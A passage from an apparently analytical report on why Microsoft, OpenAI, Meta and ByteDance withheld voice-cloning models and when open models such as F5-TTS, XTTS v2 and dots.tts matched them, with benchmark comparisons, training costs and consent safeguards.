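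It is unclear whether any of these services use VALL-E. The closest link is in Microsoft's post of 31 January 2024, *Azure AI Speech launches new zero-shot TTS models for Personal Voice*, which introduces two models, Dragon and Phoenix, and mentions VALL-E and VALL-E X among several recent research approaches to voice cloning. It does not say that Dragon or Phoenix is based on them. The announcement of DragonV2.1 describes that model only as a transformer, the type of neural network that VALL-E and most language models use. Microsoft's product teams may well have borrowed ideas from VALL-E, but these documents do not establish that they did.

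### What Microsoft gave up

Microsoft lost little revenue by keeping VALL-E out of its products, because it could sell the same ability in other models. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) reports a test in 11 languages in which 45.5% of responses favoured the model's speech, 44% favoured real recordings, and the rest were ties. The company also found the model's imitations indistinguishable from the speaker's real voice. Microsoft was therefore selling what it considered human-level voice cloning while its notice about VALL-E 2 was still online.

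Customers of the new service still had to apply for access to cloning, and Microsoft AI wrote that only authorised voices would work. Keeping VALL-E closed also suits Microsoft commercially, because a free version would compete with Azure's paid service.

Some people who could have benefited lost out. Chen and colleagues hoped their work might help people with aphasia, which impairs language, or ALS, which can take away the ability to speak. Someone losing their voice could record a short sample and later have the text they typed read aloud in their own voice. But Azure's original rules for personal voice did not allow apps to read out text written by users, which this use requires. Microsoft invited customers with other uses to contact it, so it may have made exceptions. By June 2026 it listed speech impairments among the uses of MAI-Voice-2.

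Outside researchers also had no official model to test or improve. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft had met the same problem when they could not measure speaker similarity for AudioLM, a Google model that was not open source. They benefited from other groups' openness, since they could run YourTTS, whose developers had published the weights, and could build VALL-E on another group's open codec.

### A published method

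Microsoft kept the finished models private but gave other researchers most of what they needed to build their own. Wang and colleagues described the structure of both models, the number of layers and the training settings. The training recordings and the codec were publicly available. The team had used 16 Nvidia V100 graphics processors, a model already several years old, and this much computing power was ordinary for a university or company, though substantial for a hobbyist.

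The 2024 paper made the task look even easier. Chen and colleagues found that training on 10,000 hours of speech gave results similar to training on 50,000 hours when tested on LibriSpeech, although performance dropped below 10,000 hours. They also described repetition-aware sampling as a short series of steps, which a programmer could add to an existing copy of VALL-E.

Others rebuilt the original VALL-E, and a third-party demonstration, Hugging Face's *VALL-E*, is online. Research groups also extended the method. Chen and colleagues listed ELLA-V, designed to make fewer word errors, and BASE TTS, which scaled the approach up to a billion weights and 100,000 hours of speech.

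OpenAI had been more cautious with GPT-2, at first holding back its training code and dataset as well. Microsoft's approach did little to stop capable research teams, who could follow the paper, but people who could not train a model had to wait for someone else to publish one.

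## The open voice-cloning models that circulated meanwhile

When Microsoft described VALL-E in January 2023, the best zero-shot voice cloner available to download was YourTTS, which imitated speakers much less well. By October 2024, F5-TTS was available to download. It clearly outperformed VALL-E and was roughly as good as VALL-E 2 at reading text aloud in a voice it hadn't been trained on. Some developers had caught up by rebuilding VALL-E from Microsoft's paper, and others by designing their own models.

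### Rebuilding VALL-E from the paper

The developer of one popular rebuild of VALL-E published code that could train the model on a single graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, but withheld well-trained weights to prevent abuse. Withholding them achieved little, because other people could use the code to train their own. One group used it to rebuild VALL-E X, the version that works across languages, and published finished weights on 14 August 2023, seven months after Microsoft's first paper. To clone a voice, users needed 3 to 10 seconds of the person's speech and a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The MIT licence let them use the model commercially.

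The group had far less data than Microsoft. *Demo of reproduced VALL-E X* lists 704 hours of English, 598 of Chinese and 437 of Japanese, while Microsoft used more than 70,000 hours of English and 10,000 of Chinese. The page has audio samples from both models but no scores, so it is hard to say how much the smaller dataset reduced quality.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a better-measured version of VALL-E for *Amphion*, an open-source toolkit for generating speech and music. It had 250 million weights and was trained on 45,000 hours of speech, three-quarters of what Microsoft had used. They gave it the first three seconds of a recording and had it continue in the same voice, then scored the results with Microsoft's tools. The rebuild had a word error rate of 3.4%, against 3.8% for Microsoft's model, and both had a speaker similarity of 0.51. The rebuild's test clips were 10 to 20 seconds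 long, like its training clips, whereas Microsoft tested on clips of 4 to 10 seconds. The scores therefore do not show that the rebuild was better, but it was probably about as good at this task.

Rebuilding the model still took skill. In *VALL-E Revisited*, Bozik, Verberne and Borekens (2024) described several problems in working from the paper. One of VALL-E's two component models was unstable during training, and the usual accuracy measures did not reliably show whether the model was learning. The generated speech was unintelligible unless they restricted which parts of the sequence the model could use exactly as they had during training. They trained on only 221 hours of clean speech and judged the results high quality. However, they published samples instead of scores, so their claim that VALL-E needs little data is weakly supported.

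A capable team could therefore train a replacement for the missing weights using public recordings, a few graphics processors and some months of trial and error. From August 2023, everyone else could download a finished rebuild. *An unofficial PyTorch implementation of VALL-E* later offered another set of weights, which its software downloads automatically, and according to Amphion, its own later version can run without a graphics processor.

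### XTTS v2 and VoiceCraft

Coqui's XTTS v2 model was popular by January 2024, when the GitHub repository that hosted it had 26,000 stars. VoiceCraft appeared that March with its code and weights publicly available.

The model's paper, *VoiceCraft* (2024), includes a listening test of several voice-cloning models, each given a voice sample about three seconds long. Listeners rated 80 sentences, half from audiobooks and half from YouTube. The researchers could not get Microsoft's VALL-E, so they trained their own version using the popular open code and the same 9,000 hours of speech as VoiceCraft.

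| Model | Word error rate | Speaker similarity | Listeners' similarity score | Listeners' naturalness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 6.6% | 0.41 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| XTTS v2 | 3.6% | 0.47 | 3.44 | 3.96 |
| VALL-E, rebuilt | 7.1% | 0.50 | 4.07 | 3.86 |
| VoiceCraft | 4.5% | 0.55 | 4.34 | 4.17 |
| Real recordings | 3.8% | 0.76 | 4.44 | 4.48 |

XTTS v2 made half as many word errors as the rebuilt VALL-E, but listeners thought its voices were much less like the speakers'. VoiceCraft did better than the rebuild on every measure. That comparison is a fair test of the two designs, but Microsoft trained its own VALL-E on more than six times as much data, so it might have done better.

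*SD-Eval* (2024) compares the open models with Microsoft's published scores. On LibriSpeech, with three-second samples, XTTS v2 had a word error rate of 5.5% and VoiceCraft 6.7%, while Microsoft had reported 5.9% for VALL-E. However, the open models probably had an easier test, since real recordings had an error rate of 0.34% in their test and 2.2% in Microsoft's.

The similarity scores are not directly comparable, because Microsoft compared VALL-E's speech with a compressed copy of the speaker's sample, whereas *SD-Eval* compared the open models' speech with the original. CLaM-TTS, another model in the table, scored 0.54 against the compressed copy and 0.49 against the original. If VALL-E's score also fell by 0.05, it would drop from 0.58 to 0.53, close to XTTS v2's 0.51 and above VoiceCraft's 0.45. By this rough estimate, the open models of early 2024 were near VALL-E's level on audiobooks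 but had not clearly passed it.

The VoiceCraft team acknowledged that criminals could use the model for impersonation and fraud, much as Microsoft had warned about VALL-E. They published it anyway, arguing that this would help researchers understand the dangers and develop countermeasures. They were also working on watermarks and ways to detect synthetic speech.

### F5-TTS and VALL-E 2

Chen, Niu and colleagues released the code and weights of *F5-TTS* in October 2024, four months after Microsoft's paper on VALL-E 2. The model estimates how long the new speech should last by comparing the length of the new text with that of the voice sample's transcript. It then starts with random noise of that duration and refines the whole recording over 16 or 32 steps, rather than predicting speech token by token. With 16 steps, it produced ten seconds of speech in about 1.5 seconds on an RTX 3090, a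 gaming graphics card.

F5-TTS scored better than the original VALL-E in similar tests. Both teams used LibriSpeech clips of 4 to 10 seconds, and Chen, Niu and colleagues also reported results from the type of speech-recognition software that Microsoft had used. With that software, F5-TTS had a word error rate of about 2.1%, against VALL-E's 5.9%. Its speaker similarity was 0.66, against 0.58. The clips were not identical, but real recordings had similar word error rates in both tests, at 1.9% and 2.2%, so the choice of clips is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

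VALL-E 2 is harder to compare. Chen, Niu and colleagues took its scores from another paper:

| Measure | VALL-E 2 | Real recordings in that test | F5-TTS | Real recordings in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 2.44% | 2.2% | 2.42% | 2.23% |
| Speaker similarity | 0.643 | 0.754 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The difference of 0.02 percentage points between the two models' word error rates does not show which is more accurate, because the models read different selections of sentences. F5-TTS looks slightly better on similarity, but that comparison has the same problem. Earlier teams had not published the list of voice samples they used, so nobody could repeat their tests exactly. Microsoft had reported a word error rate of 1.5% for VALL-E 2, and the higher figure here probably comes from different recognition software.

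The table may understate F5-TTS's ability. Chen and colleagues at Microsoft noted that LibriSpeech comes from the same audiobook project as VALL-E 2's training data. F5-TTS learned from more varied recordings, so it matched VALL-E 2 on material that suited VALL-E 2 better.

Listeners also rated F5-TTS highly on the English part of the Seed-TTS test, a widely used set of short recordings. They gave its imitations 3.89 out of 5 for similarity, compared with 3.91 for real recordings, and found its speech slightly more natural than the real recordings. VALL-E 2 was not part of this listening test.

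F5-TTS was much less reliable outside such tests. *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026) reports that F5-TTS had a word error rate of 2.2% with clean speech and 3.8% with noisy speech, but 136% with a set of "wild" recordings. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors, and at that level the speech is useless. Microsoft tested VALL-E 2 only on read speech, so it is unclear whether that model would have done better.

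Microsoft continued to develop closed models. On its page for a later model, PALLE, Microsoft reports that PALLE beat F5-TTS on LibriSpeech in speech quality, speaker similarity and intelligibility, and says it has no plans to give the public access. A free model had caught up with the VALL-E family, but not necessarily with all of Microsoft's closed models.

### The leading open models of 2026

In January 2026 the Qwen team published *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) and released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence. Qwen3-TTS clones a voice from three seconds of audio, works in ten languages and can start speaking within 97 milliseconds, fast enough for a live conversation. The dots.tts model followed in June, and *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) also classes it as open.

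These models have no published scores on the same tests as VALL-E 2, but many developers use the Seed-TTS test, which normally gives each model a sample of about three seconds. The English results below are from *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026), except for those of the real recordings, which Chen, Niu and colleagues measured:

| Model | Access | Word error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-TTS, June 2024 | Closed | 2.25% | 0.762 |
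| F5-TTS, October 2024 | Open | 2.00% | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-TTS, January 2026 | Open | 1.23% | 0.717 |
| dots.tts, June 2026 | Open | 1.30% | 0.771 |
| Real recordings | | 2.06% | 0.73 |

Both 2026 models clearly beat F5-TTS. If F5-TTS was about as good as VALL-E 2, the 2026 models were probably better than VALL-E 2 too, though this inference combines results from two different tests.

Seed-TTS, a closed model from ByteDance, was much harder for open models to match. F5-TTS made fewer word errors only four months after ByteDance described Seed-TTS, but open models took far longer to match the ByteDance model's speaker similarity. *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.792 for dots.tts across the English, Chinese and difficult Chinese parts of the test. Seed-TTS was still second in that comparison, with 0.778, two years after its release. However, ByteDance had reported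 0.790 in English for another version of Seed-TTS, slightly above the English score for dots.tts.

Open models also improved at handling poor recordings. In a *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* test using distorted samples that sound like telephone calls, dots.tts had an error rate of about 2.2% and a speaker similarity of 0.77. No clean versions of the samples exist, so the similarity score is only a rough guide to how well the model kept the speaker's voice.

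Small differences on such tests may not matter to listeners. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-TTS with three other open voice cloners, F5-TTS, XTTS v2 and Chatterbox, on read speech, meetings, emotional speech and air-traffic control. The type of speech explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of model. Qwen3-TTS led on intelligibility but did worse on prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. Listeners' rankings of the models also differed from those based on automatic measures. A few similar scores are therefore limited evidence that an open model is equivalent to one outsiders cannot test, such as VALL-E 2.

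### When open equivalents appeared

These are the most plausible dates for an open equivalent of each withheld system:

| Withheld system | Announced | Open equivalent | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | January 2023 | Around March 2024, with XTTS v2 and VoiceCraft | Moderate, but high by October 2024 |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | October 2024, with F5-TTS | Moderate for read speech, low for other kinds |
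| Voice Engine | March 2024 | By October 2024, with F5-TTS | Low |

The date for VALL-E could be a few months too late. Amphion's first version came out in November 2023, but its VALL-E weights may have followed later. The VALL-E X rebuild was available in August 2023, but it is hard to call it an equivalent without scores.

OpenAI has published no scores for Voice Engine, so the date when a comparable open model appeared is inferred indirectly. Listeners rated F5-TTS about as similar to the speaker as a real recording, so Voice Engine could hardly have sounded much more like the speaker on clean, read speech. It may still have been far better with noisy samples, emotional speech or other languages.

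By the end of July 2026, Microsoft had kept both VALL-E models closed for at least 21 months after F5-TTS appeared.

### Why voice models were cheaper to match than text models

VALL-E was small. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft gave each of its two component models 12 layers, with an internal width of 1,024 and a wider stage of 4,096 within each layer. For a standard design of this kind, the main weights are:

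weights per layer ≈ 4 × 1,024² + 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 ≈ 12.6 million

total ≈ 12.6 million × 12 layers × 2 models ≈ 302 million

That is about a fifth of the size of GPT-2 and less than a thousandth of Llama 3.1 405B. The open models that caught up with VALL-E were of similar size:

| Model | Weights | Training speech | Training hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceCraft | 830 million | 9,000 hours | 4 Nvidia A40 processors, about two weeks |
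| F5-TTS | 336 million | 95,000 hours | 8 Nvidia A100 processors, over one week |

Each training run took roughly 1,340 processor-hours, or somewhat more for F5-TTS. At an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour, each would cost less than $3,000, not counting staff, failed attempts or data preparation. The comparable figure for the Brown replica of GPT-2 is about $50,000.

Developers could also get the data and many of the parts for free. F5-TTS was trained on a public collection of about 100,000 hours of speech and used an existing open program to turn its output into sound. Chen, Niu and colleagues also trained a version with 158 million weights on 585 hours of speech, in about 40 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Its word error rate was 2.2%, as low as that of real recordings, but its speaker similarity was 0.60, against 0.66 for the full model. A small team could cheaply train a model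 that spoke clearly, but needed more data or a larger model to closely match a speaker's voice.

A voice cloner's task is also much narrower than a text model's. It has to say given words in a given voice, and once listeners can barely tell the result from a recording, there is little room for improvement in ordinary read speech. The leading text models have no such limit, and their developers keep adding abilities in programming, science and other fields, so an open text model that matches last spring's closed model is already behind the current closed models.

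Microsoft published its method, which made VALL-E easier to copy, and VALL-E 2 did not change after June 2024, so competitors were trying to match a system that stayed the same. Open models took longer to catch up with Seed-TTS, and the best of them were no longer cheap to build. The larger version of Qwen3-TTS has 1.7 billion weights, and its developers trained the series on more than 5 million hours of speech, over 50 times as much as was used for F5-TTS.

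## OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022, shortly before Microsoft described VALL-E. Like VALL-E, it can imitate a speaker without being retrained on that person, using a 15-second recording. Microsoft published its method but gave the public no access to VALL-E. OpenAI revealed little about how Voice Engine worked, but built it into ChatGPT and sold access to it through an API.

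From September 2023, people could use Voice Engine with voices OpenAI had chosen, but only a few partners could clone voices with it. In December 2025, OpenAI announced voice cloning for approved customers, probably using newer models. OpenAI has kept the weights closed throughout.

### The same model with and without cloning

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict how different speakers would say a given text. Given a new text and a 15-second sample of someone's voice, the model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result sounds like that person reading the text.

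The six preset voices in OpenAI's API work in the same way, each using a 15-second sample recorded by a professional actor. Willison (2024), in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, was surprised by this, although he already knew that a short clip could produce a good clone.

The public product therefore differed from the withheld function mainly in who supplied the voice sample. If OpenAI had let developers upload their own recordings, the same service would have become a voice cloner. Publishing the weights would have done the same, because anyone running the model could have given it any recording.

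OpenAI later gave customers more choice over the voice, partly through newer models:

| Date | What OpenAI offered | Who chose the voice |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Voice Mode in ChatGPT | OpenAI, using hired actors |
| November 2023 | Speech API with six voices | OpenAI, using hired actors |
| Late 2023 onwards | Private tests of voice cloning | About ten partners by March 2024, with the speaker's consent |
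| December 2025 | Custom Voices in the API | Eligible customers, with the speaker's consent |
| October 2026 | Voices made from a written description | Any API customer, but without a recording to copy |

### The larger pilot that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI first tested the cloning function internally, then began showing the prototype to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023. A commentator for GZERO Media recalled reading a paragraph aloud at a small meeting about a year before the public preview, then hearing a convincing copy of their own voice say things they had never said.

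OpenAI started private tests of Voice Engine with outside partners in late 2023. Spotify used it in a pilot that translated podcasts while keeping the hosts' voices, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

OpenAI planned a larger test of Voice Engine for March 2024, telling reporters that up to 100 developers would get access through an application process. By the time it announced the model publicly on 29 March, it had scaled back to about ten developers. A spokesperson said the company did so after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers.

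This explanation comes from OpenAI, but the company had little reason to invent a change of plan that it had to explain to reporters. It also seems to have had commercial plans for the model, since it applied to trademark the name Voice Engine on 19 March, ten days before the announcement (Associated Press, in Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice*, 2024).

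The GZERO Media commentator thought the risks were already clear and OpenAI did not need a limited test to understand them. That is a fair criticism of the preview as a way to discover dangers. But OpenAI also wanted to learn which uses were worth supporting and to draw attention to what synthetic voices could do, and the preview could help with both.

### Conditions for the partners

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes how five of the partners used the model. Age of Learning, an education company, used it for scripted lessons and for live conversations with pupils. HeyGen translated videos into other languages, keeping the speaker's own voice and original accent. Dimagi gave community health workers spoken feedback in languages including Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Livox offered distinctive voices to people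 who cannot speak.

Doctors at Lifespan, a non-profit health system, used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech because of a brain tumour. They took the sample from a video she had recorded for a school project, which would not have been enough for a model that needed half an hour of clean studio speech.

The partners had to accept these conditions:

- They could not impersonate a person or organisation without consent or a legal right to do so.
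- They needed explicit and informed consent from the original speaker.
- They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices.
- They had to tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated.

OpenAI also monitored how partners used the model and added an inaudible watermark so it could tell whether a recording came from Voice Engine. The ban on tools for individual users probably did the most to limit the scale of misuse. A partner could clone a voice for its own project but could not run a cloning service for the public, where checking each speaker's consent would have been much harder.

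OpenAI thought any broad release would need two more safeguards: a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" that would detect and block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

OpenAI also urged banks to stop using voice recognition to give people access to their accounts. It encouraged governments to consider rules protecting people's voices, and it called for public education about deceptive AI content and for better ways to trace where a recording came from.

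These requests suggest that OpenAI expected convincing voice cloning to spread even if it withheld Voice Engine. Start-ups were already selling the technology, and a bank that recognises customers by voice is vulnerable to any good voice-cloning tool. OpenAI wrote that people should understand where the technology was heading "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not". It therefore accepted that withholding one model would not stop voice fraud, which is part of the futility argument, but did not conclude that it should release Voice Engine.

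### Sky and Scarlett Johansson

In May 2024, Scarlett Johansson, who had played a chatbot in the film *Her*, alleged that OpenAI had copied her voice for Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices, after she refused Altman's request to license it. According to her statement in Popular Science's *OpenAI pulls ChatGPT voice that’s totally ‘not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson’* (2024), OpenAI "reluctantly agreed" to remove the voice after her lawyers sent two letters asking how the company had made it.

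Altman denied the allegation in a statement added to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), saying that Sky's voice "was never intended to resemble hers" and that OpenAI had cast the actor behind it before contacting Johansson. He apologised for not communicating better and said the company had paused Sky out of respect for Johansson. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI would not name the actor, citing her privacy.

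The available evidence supports Altman on the main point. The Washington Post reviewed documents from OpenAI and interviewed people involved in the casting. Its report, republished in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, found that the casting call was for non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices, not for a copy of Johansson. OpenAI selected the documents it shared, but the Post also spoke to the actor's agent. IT Brew (2024) reported that a synthetic media expert had found no match between Sky and Johansson's real voice.

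Nobody has shown that OpenAI used Voice Engine to clone Johansson's voice. The case is still relevant to voice cloning because OpenAI used the model to power Voice Mode, whose voices it made from recordings of hired actors. The actor behind Sky had agreed to the use of her voice, but a much more famous person with a similar voice could still object. Anyone running a no-go list would have had to decide whether Sky was too similar to Johansson, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

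Less than three weeks after the dispute began, OpenAI said it would also limit GPT-4o, a newer model that processes sound directly, to speaking in preset voices. The company described this as consistent with its caution over Voice Engine.

### Custom voices for approved customers

OpenAI still had no general voice-cloning service in March 2025, when it launched a speech model that developers could instruct to sound, for example, like a sympathetic customer service agent. In *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025), the company said that this model was also limited to preset voices, but that it would explore ways for developers to bring their own. In May, BGR reported in *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025) that only a short list of partners could use Voice Engine to clone voices.

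OpenAI loosened the restriction at the end of that year. On 15 December 2025, it announced support for custom voices for "eligible customers" in its *Changelog*. A week later Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, called this "broader access", so some customers may have had the feature earlier. Salama presented it as a way for companies to give a customer support agent or an avatar their own brand voice. He wrote that customers had to be eligible and apply through OpenAI's sales team to ensure safe use.

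By late October 2026, customers still had to go through the sales team to clone a voice from a recording. The guide from OpenAI sets out the process for those it approves:

1. The speaker records a set sentence, available in 16 languages, declaring that they own the voice and agree to OpenAI making a synthetic model of it. The system rejects any departure from the script.
2. The customer uploads that recording, followed by a separate sample of the voice, no longer than 60 seconds.
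3. The system compares the two recordings and rejects the request if the speakers do not match.
4. If the recordings pass, the customer can use the new voice in its software. An organisation can create at most 20 voices this way.

The set sentence makes it harder to clone a celebrity's voice from an interview. A fraudster can find hours of the celebrity's speech online, but almost certainly no recording of that sentence. Someone could fake the recording with an open voice cloner, but anyone who can do that convincingly can already impersonate the celebrity. Voice Engine might only give them better quality or a more convenient service.

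OpenAI's consent sentence, unlike Microsoft's, includes neither the speaker's name nor the customer's. The recording therefore shows that someone with a matching voice agreed to cloning, but not which company they thought would use the clone or for what purpose. OpenAI has to rely on its contract and its review of each customer to cover those points.

The Lifespan patient might also have been unable to read the consent sentence, because she had lost her fluent speech before the doctors copied her voice. OpenAI may make exceptions, and people who know they will lose their speech can record their consent in advance, but a strict consent test excludes some of the people with the best reasons to use voice cloning.

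The process includes a check on the speaker's consent, the first safeguard OpenAI proposed in 2024 for a broad release. OpenAI's guide does not mention a no-go list, though the company might still need one if it opened cloning to everybody. For now, the limit of 20 voices largely rules out a public cloning service built on the API, much as the terms for the original partners did.

On 16 October 2026, OpenAI gave all API customers another way to create voices, by writing a description such as a calm adult voice with an American accent and a medium pitch. The system needs no recording, and customers may not ask it to imitate a named person, so this is not voice cloning. But a generated voice could still sound like someone by chance, as Johansson thought Sky sounded like her, and the guide warns that voices may not be unique.

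OpenAI's *Changelog* through 24 November 2026 shows no later decision to open voice cloning from recordings to all customers. ChatGPT still uses predefined voices, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the model now behind them as having safeguards against imitating real people. At the end of July, OpenAI began adding a SynthID watermark to supported audio from this model and opened its tool for checking such audio to the public. The watermark in the 2024 preview was meant for OpenAI to trace recordings itself. Listeners can now check a recording too, provided the speech came from a supported OpenAI product.

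### Whether custom voices are still Voice Engine

OpenAI now sells the kind of voice cloning it once reserved for its partners, but the product probably runs on different models. The guide does not mention Voice Engine. Salama linked Custom Voices to several new speech models, including an updated version of one launched in March 2025. OpenAI had said the March 2025 model was built on the GPT-4o family, which in 2024 it had distinguished from "previous models like Voice Engine".

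OpenAI may soon remove Voice Engine from its API. On 1 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down two older speech models, tts-1 and tts-1-hd, on 6 January 2027. These are most likely the Voice Engine models that it released with preset voices in November 2023, though the notice does not identify them as such. OpenAI recommends a newer hosted model as the replacement and does not offer the weights of the old ones.

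OpenAI gave more people access to voice cloning but kept Voice Engine's weights closed. They were still closed in early December 2026, about 26 months after the release of F5-TTS, the most plausible open equivalent.

### Why the wait was so long

OpenAI announced custom voices for eligible customers almost 21 months after the public preview. The 2024 elections are a good explanation for why it cut back the pilot in March 2024, but they explain the whole delay less well. OpenAI wrote that the risks were "especially top of mind in an election year", and authorities in New Hampshire were already investigating robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden. BGR suggested that the company may have wanted to avoid controversy during the campaign. However, OpenAI waited another 13 months after the US election in November 2024.

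The Sky dispute began about seven weeks after that first decision, so it cannot have caused it. It may have made OpenAI more cautious afterwards, because a public complaint about a voice the company had cast itself gave it good reason to hesitate before letting customers upload voices of their own. But the evidence for this is only circumstantial. When OpenAI discussed custom voices again in March 2025, it mentioned its safety standards and continuing talks with policymakers and creative workers, but not Johansson.

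The dispute also made the legal risk more visible. Android Authority (2024) reported that lawyers thought Johansson might still have a case, even though documents indicated that OpenAI had hired another actor. If a company can face a claim over a voice that resembles a celebrity's, it could face a stronger one over a customer's deliberate copy. OpenAI's later rules fit this concern, since recorded consent and a review of each customer would help it defend itself in court. The rules would also help prevent fraud, so it is unclear from them which concern mattered more.

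OpenAI also had less commercial need to hurry than a company that sold only voice cloning. It already sold speech in preset voices, which are good enough for reading an article aloud or answering most customer calls. But it saw some demand for cloning. It had applied for the Voice Engine trademark and planned to admit up to 100 developers, and competitors were already selling voice cloning. By 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offered custom voices made from clips of up to two minutes.

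The feedback OpenAI received about safety is a better explanation for why it dropped the pilot than a weak commercial incentive, which cannot explain the decision because OpenAI had already described the pilot to reporters. But its income from preset voices then allowed it to spend time on the consent process without giving up the larger market for AI speech. When Salama announced broader access, he described customers who wanted a distinctive voice for their brand, which suggests that demand from businesses had become more important to the company.

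These explanations concern hosted access, because even the plan for 100 developers would have kept the model on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI had stronger reasons to withhold the weights, since publishing them would have let users skip its consent check and let other companies sell the same voices.

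## Voice models released in part or withdrawn

OpenAI could limit Voice Engine to preset voices because it ran the model on its own servers. ByteDance, the Paris research laboratory Kyutai and the French company Mistral tried to put a similar limit on downloadable speech models. They published most of the weights but left out the part that processes new voice samples, so users could choose only from the voices supplied.

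Meta and Microsoft had both published many other models but were more restrictive with voice cloning. Meta announced a voice cloner called Voicebox in 2023 but published neither the model nor its code. Microsoft published one called VibeVoice in August 2025 and withdrew much of it within two weeks.

### Meta's Voicebox

Meta announced Voicebox on 16 June 2023, five months after Microsoft described VALL-E. Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) reports that the company trained the model on more than 50,000 hours of public-domain audiobooks in six languages. The model learned to predict a missing segment of speech from the speech around it and the segment's transcript. It could clone a voice from a two-second sample.

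In Meta's English tests, Voicebox had a word error rate of 1.9%, against 5.9% for VALL-E, and a speaker similarity of 0.681, against 0.580. It was also up to 20 times as fast. It could fill gaps in recordings, so it could also edit them, such as by removing a dog's bark or replacing a misspoken word. Someone could presumably use this to change a few words in a genuine recording of another person, and listeners might find the change harder to spot than an entirely fake recording.

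Meta said it was not making the Voicebox model or code public "at this time" because of the potential risks of misuse. It published a paper and audio samples, and described a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech. The Independent noted that Meta did not name specific harms.

Ten days before the announcement, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's text model LLaMA. Meta had offered LLaMA only to approved researchers, but the full model appeared online within days, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The letter may have made Meta more careful with Voicebox, but in July 2023 the company still released the weights of its next text model, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted the licence.

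Like Microsoft, Meta withheld its model, Voicebox, but published the method. Voicebox uses flow matching, the noise-refining technique that F5-TTS later adopted. Microsoft later listed Voicebox's speaker similarity on LibriSpeech as 0.662 and its word error rate as 1.9%, close to F5-TTS's 0.66 and 2.4%. The tests may have differed in detail, but from October 2024 F5-TTS is a plausible open equivalent for read speech. Meta does not appear to have released the Voicebox model since.

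### Publishing a model without its encoder

Many voice cloners have three main parts. An encoder turns a voice sample into a compact set of numbers describing how the speaker sounds. A generator uses those numbers and the new text to produce a description of the new speech, which a decoder turns into sound. A user needs the generator and decoder to produce any speech, but needs the encoder only to add a voice.

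A developer can therefore release a working model that doesn't clone voices:

1. The developer runs the encoder on recordings it has chosen and saves the results as voice files.
2. It publishes the generator, the decoder and the voice files, and keeps the encoder.
3. A user picks a voice file and types some text, and the model reads the text in that voice.
4. If the user has a recording of somebody else, the published software cannot convert it into a voice file.

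Withholding the encoder restricts a voice model only if the encoder is not already public. VALL-E used EnCodec, which anyone could download, so Microsoft could not have restricted a published VALL-E this way.

Leaving out the encoder is a stronger safeguard than training a model to refuse harmful requests, because people who want to clone a voice have to find or build a replacement. But the developer cannot prevent them from doing so, and once one person has published a replacement, everyone else can use it.

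### ByteDance's MegaTTS 3

ByteDance released MegaTTS 3 on 22 March 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to the company's *MegaTTS 3* (2025). The model speaks Chinese and English, and its main part has 450 million weights. Nine months earlier, ByteDance had described the model's predecessor, Seed-TTS, which it kept entirely closed.

ByteDance wrote on the model card that it had not uploaded the encoder's weights "for security issues". It supplied ready-made voice files instead. Researchers who needed other voices could upload clips of up to 24 seconds to a request queue. ByteDance promised to convert the clips after verifying that they were "free from safety issues", but did not say what it would check for.

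The queue resembled hosted access because ByteDance ran the encoder and decided which voices to accept. However, ByteDance put the finished files in a shared folder, so once it had approved a voice, anyone with the link could generate any speech in that voice.

Some users objected. twpc's *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3* argued that withholding the encoder cast doubt on ByteDance's commitment to open source, and that a full release would let the community find and fix vulnerabilities. The vulnerability argument works well for software flaws, which can be fixed sooner when more people look for them, but it applies poorly to voice cloning, where the danger comes from a model that works as intended. The request also made a stronger point, that researchers cannot fully study an incomplete model.

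Outsiders then supplied a replacement encoder. The public web demo *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning* credits an independent developer with making cloning possible. The files in drbaph's *MegaTTS3-WaveVAE* date from about July 2025, so ByteDance's restriction lasted roughly four months.

ByteDance's restriction on MegaTTS 3 probably prevented little harm even in those months, because anyone it turned away could use F5-TTS, which had been available in full since October 2024. The makers of the web demo called MegaTTS 3 "by no means the best voice cloning solution".

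### Kyutai's change of approach

On 22 May 2025, Kyutai announced Unmute, software that lets people hold spoken conversations with text models. It promised to open-source everything within a few weeks except voice cloning, which it said it would make available "in a controlled way" (Kyutai, 2025).

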